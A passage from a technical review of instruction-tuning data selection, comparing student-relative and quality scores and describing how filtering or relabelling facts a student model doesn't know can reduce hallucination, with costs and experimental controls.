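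The researchers found the formula by symbolic regression, a search over many possible formulas for one that fits the data. For each of five question sets, they built 17 training sets, mostly from reasoning by Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4. They trained eight students on them and looked for the formula that best predicted the results. Some of the same scores appear in Xu and colleagues' study, with very different correlations:

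| Score | Chat answers (Xu and colleagues) | Reasoning data (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-model compatibility | – | 0.61 |
| Best reward model alone | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| CAR | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| IFD, computed with the student | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity given the instruction | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity without the instruction | – | −0.55 |

Only the reward model did well in both. IFD fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and CAR did worse than the better of the two reward models that Huang and colleagues tried. Their own score's lead over that reward model is probably inflated, because they chose the score's form and constants to maximize this same correlation and describe no held-out students or question sets.

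The measure in the bottom row is more useful than its sign suggests, since a developer can prefer low values. On the two mathematics sets, low perplexity without the question predicted results better than the new score (0.80 compared with 0.65 on MATH, and 0.64 compared with 0.61 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems). On the three sets of commonsense questions, it did much worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.60. Its success may be partly due to length, because the first words of a text are the hardest to predict and count for more when the text is short.

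Huang and colleagues also trained students on the top 12.5% of the data by each score. The table shows the average gain in points, for each group of tests, from using their score instead of quality alone. "Rescored" means they scored and selected the data again before every epoch.

| Student | Commonsense, scored once | Commonsense, rescored | Mathematics, scored once | Mathematics, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
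| Gemma 2B | 2.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

Accounting for the student helped in every case, but with one round of scoring the benefit on commonsense questions was small for every model except Gemma. Rescoring helped more, but it also exposes the student to more of the data, and it added about 53% to the training time.

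The paper's most striking result is less reliable. Qwen2.5 3B scored 11.4 on MATH after training on all the data and 69.0 with rescored selection. But with all the data, the 1.5B model scored 31.4 and the 7B model 76.0, so something other than the choice of data probably went wrong in the 3B model's full-data run.

### A simple ratio

Of the four predictors Necula and colleagues compared, the best was answer length divided by prompt length, which is far simpler than any of the scores above. The others were total length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. None of the four uses the student's predictions, so the study can't show whether absolute or student-relative scores are better.

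Much of the apparent value of similarity in meaning came from the ratio. On FLAN, a large mixture of language tasks, examples with middling similarity gave the best results, but that group also contained nearly half of the examples with the highest ratios. When the researchers removed high-ratio examples and sorted the rest again, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with high similarity hardly changed the results for the ratio.

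The ratio should work because the student learns mainly from answer tokens, and the top group has more of them in a training set of the same total size. In FLAN, the median prompt in the top group had 44 tokens and the median answer about 25. In the other two groups, the median prompt had about 114 tokens and the median answer three. By these medians, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in the top group and under 3% in the others, so the top group gives the student more than ten times as many answer tokens to learn from.

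The ratio clearly lowered perplexity on held-out data. Its effect on the judge's scores is much less certain, because the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily and each training run used a single random seed.

### Combining the scores

The comparisons support using both kinds of score, but how they are combined matters. NOVA averages two rankings, CAR divides a rating by a function of the loss, and Hu and colleagues discard wrong answers before they consider the student.

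*LASER* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and trained five base models on them. Ranking by quality or difficulty alone clearly beat random selection, but ranking by the product of the two scores did worse than ranking by either one. The difficulty score predicts how often an average model fails at an instruction, so it is absolute, like the quality score, but the same problem could arise with a difficulty score specific to the student.

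One reason is that quality and difficulty can conflict. In mathematics, their correlation was −0.43, since hard problems tend to have more bad solutions. The top of a ranking over the whole pool can also fill up with similar examples. The product became useful when Mirza and colleagues set a quota for each of seven kinds of task and took the top example from each cluster of similar examples. Training on the examples selected by the full method then beat training on the whole pool for four of the five models.

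Filtering by quality first and then choosing by fit to the student avoids some of this trouble. Ratings are better at finding bad answers than at finding the best one. Xu and colleagues had one teacher write five answers to each instruction and used a reward model to choose among them. One student scored 13.9 with the top-rated answers, 13.8 with randomly sampled ones and only 12.0 with the lowest-rated. Once the bad answers are gone, higher quality adds little, so the remaining answers can be chosen by fit.

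The data-model compatibility score worked much like this, at least for Gemma 2B on MATH. It nearly always selected the top 5% of examples by quality and rarely selected any from outside the top 20%. Its selection from the examples in between changed as the student learned. Huang and colleagues estimate that rescoring only the top 20% would cut the extra training time from 53% to about 11%.

### From mathematics to facts

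Student-relative scores show their clearest gains in mathematics, and there is good reason to doubt that these gains carry over to factual answers. A mathematics problem can have 25 correct solutions that differ in method, order and detail, so choosing the one that suits the student doesn't sacrifice correctness. But every correct answer to "Where was Ilona Tarsenyi born?" names Szeged, so whichever one is chosen, student B is trained on a fact that is new to it.

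A student can also apply a mathematical method to new problems, which it can't do with a fact like Tarsenyi's birthplace. A method for solving quadratic equations helps with thousands of problems, so a solution somewhat beyond the student can be excellent training data. The tests differ too, because a mathematics benchmark usually gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A student could therefore pick up a habit of guessing from its training data without losing points.

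Longer answers leave more room for choice, but selecting for low learning cost would often give bad choices, because learning cost averages the loss over the answer's tokens, as perplexity does. Of the two invented 100-token answers in the discussion of perplexity, one contains an unknown fact and has an average loss of 0.665, and the other has odd phrasing and an average loss of 0.9. If the student's internal states are similar for both, the first answer's learning cost is only 55 to 74% of the second's, depending on λ, so the first would be selected. A correctness check wouldn't remove it, because the fact is true.

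The data-model compatibility score could do worse. Suppose two factual questions have one-word answers of equal quality, and student B's loss on each word is 9.9 without the question. With the question, the loss falls to 0.5 if B knows the fact and 6.2 if it doesn't, so D is −9.4 for the known fact and −3.7 for the unknown one. M_low scores the unknown fact about 12 points higher, while raising an answer's quality from 1.2 to 4 adds only 4.5 points. M_high gives the known fact a lead of 77%. The formula would therefore favour unknown facts for weak students, which have the most gaps in their knowledge.

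The length ratio has a similar bias. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the student usually has to supply the content itself. Necula and colleagues contrast a request to write a Yelp review, which has a high ratio, with a request to classify a long review as positive or negative, which has a low one. A biography of Tarsenyi in reply to a six-word question would rank very high, while a summary of a supplied article about her would rank low, even though the article provides all the facts the student needs.

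## What would a filter that accounts for the student's knowledge have to measure?

Scores that pick good mathematics solutions can favor facts the student doesn't know, so a filter for factual data needs its own measurements. Most of these apply to individual claims, because a true, well-written biography can contain both facts the student knows and facts it doesn't. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite comes close to such a filter, but it doesn't check whether claims are true or whether the student's knowledge changes during training.

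### Claims that need the student's knowledge

A filter has to separate the claims a student must supply itself from opinions, general reasoning and facts given in the instruction. For example, a summary of a supplied article about Tarsenyi takes its facts from the article, so the filter doesn't need to test whether student B remembers them. A language model can sort the claims by reading the instruction and the answer, without access to the student. Sorting also reduces the amount of testing, since 38% of the claims in Becker and colleagues' data needed no test.

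A developer can also sort whole examples. For the Alpaca experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to flag the examples that contained factual knowledge, then tested the student only on those. This is enough when an answer contains one fact, but a biography contains many, so sorting only shows the developer which examples to check fact by fact.

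When it is unclear whether a claim needs knowledge, it makes sense to test it. Wrongly skipping the test lets an unknown fact into training, while an unnecessary test wastes only a few questions. Code may be an exception, because many claims there describe how a program is built. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, the student failed the test on a claim about match expressions, a programming construct, and the model that edited the answer then rewrote the program itself as a chain of if/else statements.

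### How reliably the student recalls each claim

Next, the filter asks the student about each remaining claim in several phrasings. It should record the share of correct answers as well as a verdict, because partly known facts made the best training data in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues.

The precision of that share depends on the number of answers. If a student gives the right answer with probability p and its n answers are independent, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a fact that the student recalls half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points with Becker and colleagues' ten answers and 4 points with SliCK's 170. The actual errors are larger because a student tends to repeat itself when asked the same question twice. Answers that neither support nor contradict the claim also provide no information, and they made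 up about 25% of Qwen 3 4B's replies to the test questions and 15% of OLMo 3 7B's.

The developer then has to choose a threshold. Becker and colleagues tried stricter rules than their standard one, each time with 100 refusals in the training data. The table shows the share of Qwen 3 4B's claims that had support under each rule, with the number of supported claims in brackets.

| Rule for keeping a claim | Claims kept in training | Biographies | Other subjects |
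|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 43.9% (2,989) | 82.8% (6,006) |
| No contradicting answers | 62.3% | 49.3% (2,802) | 84.3% (5,312) |
| Three questions with both answers supporting | 53.6% | 49.8% (3,198) | 82.3% (5,206) |

The rule in the last row improved both measures on biographies, which cover many obscure people. On other subjects, it reduced the number of supported claims by 800 and brought no improvement. A developer therefore needs to know what users will ask about to choose a good threshold.

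### Whether the claim is true

A student can recall a falsehood as reliably as a fact. One prompt in Becker and colleagues' data quotes lyrics and asks for the song. The target answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but all ten of Qwen 3 4B's replies named "Beautiful Day" by U2. Recall Rewrite removed the correct claim, but would have kept "Beautiful Day" if the target answer had named it.

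A developer can't verify the student's knowledge by inspecting its internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its output is true. The check has to use outside evidence, which an absolute rater with access to sources already provides.

Outside evidence also has gaps. In Becker and colleagues' evaluations, a model labeled each claim true, false or, if the retrieved sources neither confirmed nor refuted it, "not known". The evaluations left the "not known" claims out of the score, but a filter has to keep or cut them. Many will be about obscure subjects, so the recall test will probably remove most of them anyway.

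### Whether new facts resemble stored ones

If new facts do harm by interfering with similar stored facts, the filter needs to estimate how closely each new subject resembles those the student already knows. Kaplan and colleagues measured this from the base model's internal representations before training, and their ranking of invented place names was the same at every layer after the earliest ones. The measurement takes little compute, but no one has shown how similar a new subject must be to known ones before a claim about it is worth removing.

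The filter should also count unknown facts separately for each kind of question. Dang and colleagues first ran their experiment on invented people, then repeated it with real facts from Wikidata. They trained a small Qwen model on 500 examples of each of four kinds of question, and replaced all the examples of one kind with unknown facts. Accuracy on that kind dropped by 37% on average, compared with 3% on the other three kinds and 7% on a broad mixture of questions. Counting by kind requires no extra tests of the student, only a label on each claim, such as "birthplace" or "year of death".

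### The cost of dropping whole answers

Once the filter has found unknown claims, the simplest response is to drop every answer that contains one. This throws away a great deal of good material. Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims in Becker and colleagues' data. If an answer has ten such claims, and each is known with the same probability and independently of the others, the chance that the student knows all ten is

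0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

The filter would keep only about 10% of the answers. The discarded answers would contain an average of 7.7 known claims out of ten, and the filter would remove about 87% of all the known claims in the dataset.

Whether a student knows one claim in a real answer is not independent of whether it knows the others. A student whose training data never mentioned Tarsenyi will probably know none of the four claims about her, while one trained on her biography may know them all. Unknown claims therefore cluster in some answers, and other answers have none. In Becker and colleagues' data, about a third of the answers (1,127 of 3,467) kept every claim.

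Clustering may not fully explain the higher figure, because answers also differ in length. Suppose the claims are independent, and half the answers have two claims and half have 18. The average is still ten, but the student would know every claim in 63% of the short answers and 1.6% of the long ones, or 32% of all answers.

A filter that drops whole answers also keeps mostly short ones, so a student trained on the remainder would see few examples of how to write a long answer. Errors in the recall test make this worse. If the test wrongly fails 5% of the claims a student knows, the filter will reject about 40% of ten-claim answers in which the student knows every claim.

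### Cutting, rewriting and declining

Cutting only the unknown claims, as in the shorter version of the Tarsenyi biography, preserves much more. When a fact is too central to cut, rewriting it may work. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, an answer to the tongue-twister about how much wood a woodchuck would chuck relied on the fact that woodchucks eat up to one pound of vegetation a day. The student didn't know this, so the editing model changed the figure to "a modest amount" and adjusted the conclusion to match.

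Other edits made answers worse. One prompt was the opening words of the song "What Is Love", and the target answer asked whether the user wanted to know more about it. After the edit, the answer still asked about "the song" but no longer identified it.

The filter therefore has to measure whether the edited answer is still useful, which a quality rater is well suited to judge. The rater should see the instruction and the edited answer, and decide whether the answer is coherent and does what the user asked. It shouldn't use the usual scale, because raters tend to reward detail and would give lower scores to nearly every successfully shortened answer.

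Nothing useful remains if the instruction is "Where was Ilona Tarsenyi born?" and student B doesn't know. The developer can drop the pair or change the answer to "I don't know". The results of Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling experiment, converted to shares of all the test questions, show what the developer gains and loses by relabelling:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
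|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling the data prevented about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, relabelling raises the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. Most uses of a chatbot for factual questions probably meet that condition.

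Relabelling can go much worse than this. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier study in which relabelling cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, because the model also declined questions it could have answered. They attribute this partly to conflicting labels. Two questions can look almost identical to the model, yet one keeps its answer and the other is relabelled "I don't know" because the model happened to get it wrong.

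To fix this, they measure certainty as well as correctness. For open questions, they sample ten answers, count how many are correct and measure how similar they are. Among the questions the model usually gets wrong, they use "I don't know" as the answer only for the least certain, and among those it usually gets right, they keep the original answer only for the most certain. This separates the two groups but discards many of the partly known facts that worked best in other experiments.

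The choice of low-certainty questions has some independent support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes associated errors, which are false answers that draw on something the model associates with the subject, from unassociated errors, which don't. In one test, researchers trained a LLaMA model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it got right. The model then declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. The same training on associated errors generalized poorly.

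The student made the U2 mistake so consistently that it is probably an associated error. Recall Rewrite turned that answer into a refusal, which may have taught the student little about when to decline. If so, the developer would do better to drop such examples than to relabel them.

### Knowledge that changes during training

All these tests describe the base model, but the student's knowledge changes once training begins. Zhu and colleagues measure the change with what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tune the model briefly on the questions it answers most accurately and confidently, then test it again on all the questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5, although the rehearsal was meant to add no new knowledge.

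The 69% overstates how many facts changed from unknown to known, since a rise from 0.20 to 0.22 counts as an improvement. But when the student does learn an answer, an "I don't know" label for that question becomes false, and further training on the label teaches the student to decline a question it can now answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore do not relabel any question on which the student improved in rehearsal, which requires testing the whole dataset a second time.

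Later stages of training can make a student's knowledge worse. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning in which a model reasons at length before it answers and is rewarded only for its final answer. If the answer is right, the update also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. They collected such statements from six open models, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the update that reinforced it.

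Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, while recall of similar statements that had received no reward rose by 0.17. The rise was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about these statements. The effect is fairly small, and choosing a false statement from a list is different from volunteering it. Still, a recall test after this stage would count some of these false statements as things the student knows, and the developer would need a truth check to catch them.

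### The cost for 100,000 examples

SliCK requires 170 answers per question, so a dataset of 100,000 short factual questions would need 17 million answers. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million for their own data, and they cite this computation as a reason for studying only one model.

Long answers need more questions but can make do with fewer samples of each. With ten claims per answer, five questions per claim and two samples per question, the student has to generate

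100,000 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 10 million replies

before anyone checks a single one. Using SliCK's 170 answers for every claim would take 170 million.

The replies are short, so a small student could generate ten million of them in about 11 hours on one GPU, assuming 20 tokens per reply and 5,000 tokens per second. The outside model that extracts the claims, writes the questions, judges the replies and edits the answers costs extra. Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 for these steps on 3,468 examples, which scales to about $1,270 for 100,000. A company could afford that, but Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large instruction-tuning datasets without cheaper approximations.

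About two-thirds of the $43.98 went on extracting claims and writing questions, which don't depend on the student. Developers can reuse the results for a second student, reducing the cost of the outside model to about $410 per 100,000 examples. Dataset publishers could release the claims and test questions with their data, as they now do with quality ratings, and leave each developer to run the student and judge its replies. Becker and colleagues have released their claims and questions.

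### Cheaper routes

A developer may not need to test the whole dataset. KnownPatch, the method by Dang and colleagues that puts known examples at the end of training, needs them to make up only 5 to 20% of the total. For a dataset of 100,000 examples, 5% is 5,000. If the student knows every claim in a third of the answers, the developer can stop after testing about 15,000, which takes 1.5 million replies instead of 10 million. If only 10% of the answers pass, finding 5,000 takes 5 million replies.

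With a patch of 20%, the student did slightly better on a separate set of real-world questions than a student trained entirely on known facts. The patch also reduced errors on an attribute, such as people's university subjects, when it contained no known facts about that attribute. This suggests that the known examples do more than replay particular facts.

The results come from short questions and mostly from small models. In a general instruction dataset, the last few thousand examples may also strongly influence style. A patch of the answers most likely to pass a recall test would be full of short answers, so the developer should match the patch's mix of tasks and lengths to the rest of the data.

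Meta took a different route with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "knowledge probing" procedure that creates new training data instead of filtering existing answers:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 to that question.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers are correct, using the snippet as the reference.
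5. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers are informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, generate a refusal as the training answer.

This avoids splitting long answers into claims, and the developer can choose how many snippets to use. Judging is also easier, because the model only has to compare an answer with the snippet. But the procedure doesn't address unknown facts elsewhere in the instruction data. It relies on the added refusals to teach the student when to hold back, while other examples may still teach it to guess. The snippets can also be wrong because, as the Llama 3 developers acknowledge, pre-training data isn't always correct. They collected a small set of labelled examples for sensitive topics where false statements are common.

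Some newer models seem to acquire part of this caution after SFT. Becker and colleagues tested released versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from several stages of training on 500 biographies. The version after SFT declined 9 of them, the version after preference training declined 200, and the version after reinforcement learning declined 229. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. Becker and colleagues did not test whether filtered SFT data would add to these gains, so developers who plan these later stages can't yet tell how much the filter would help.

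Any developer can reduce the amount of testing by starting with an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen answers. The audit takes about 100,000 replies and shows which kinds of question have the most unknown claims in their answers. The developer can then run the full test on only those kinds.

### Testing the filter

Finally, the developer has to show that the filter improves the student, and that the improvement comes from matching the data to what the student knows. Comparing students trained on filtered and unfiltered data can't show the cause of the improvement, because filtering changes several things at once.

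The amount of data alone can change how well a student recalls facts. Ye and colleagues trained Llama models on sets of different sizes and got the best accuracy with only 240 examples, at every level of knownness they chose. When the training facts were ones LLaMA-3-8B had never completed correctly, 1,920 examples gave accuracy 8.86 points lower than 240 did. A filter that discards most of the data could therefore appear to work simply because it leaves less to train on. A fair comparison needs the same number of examples in each set and answers of similar length. A good control is to randomly cut as many claims from each answer as the filter removes.

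Each set must also contain the same share of refusals, because Becker and colleagues' filtered student lost most of its lead on biographies when its training data contained fewer refusals. If the shares are equal, any remaining difference is more likely to come from the claims.

A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a student has stopped answering, so the results should give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. It also helps to know whether the student refused the questions it would have got wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a test of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model may decline questions in a first pass, then has to answer them in a second.

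Suppose a student answers 60 of 100 questions, declines the other 40, and gets 36 right, an accuracy of 60%. If it gets only 4 of the other 40 right when forced to answer them, it mostly declined questions it didn't know. If it gets 24 right, its accuracy on those is also 60%, so its choice of which questions to decline was no better than random.

The last requirement is a second student. The developer filters the data once for each student, then trains both students on both versions. If P(A, b) is the performance of student A on the data filtered for student B, the benefit of matching is

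M = ½ · [P(A, a) − P(A, b) + P(B, b) − P(B, a)]

M is positive if each student does better with its own version. If M is close to zero but both versions beat the random cuts, the filter is probably removing facts that neither student has learned, and a simple measure of how obscure a fact is might be enough and take less compute.

Before training anything, a developer can count the claims that only one of two students knows. In Becker and colleagues' data, OLMo 3 7B knew 80.7% of the claims, about as many as Qwen 3 4B, but the two models may not have known the same ones. A developer can check this by comparing the released labels for each claim. If the models knew nearly the same claims, one filtered dataset could serve both.
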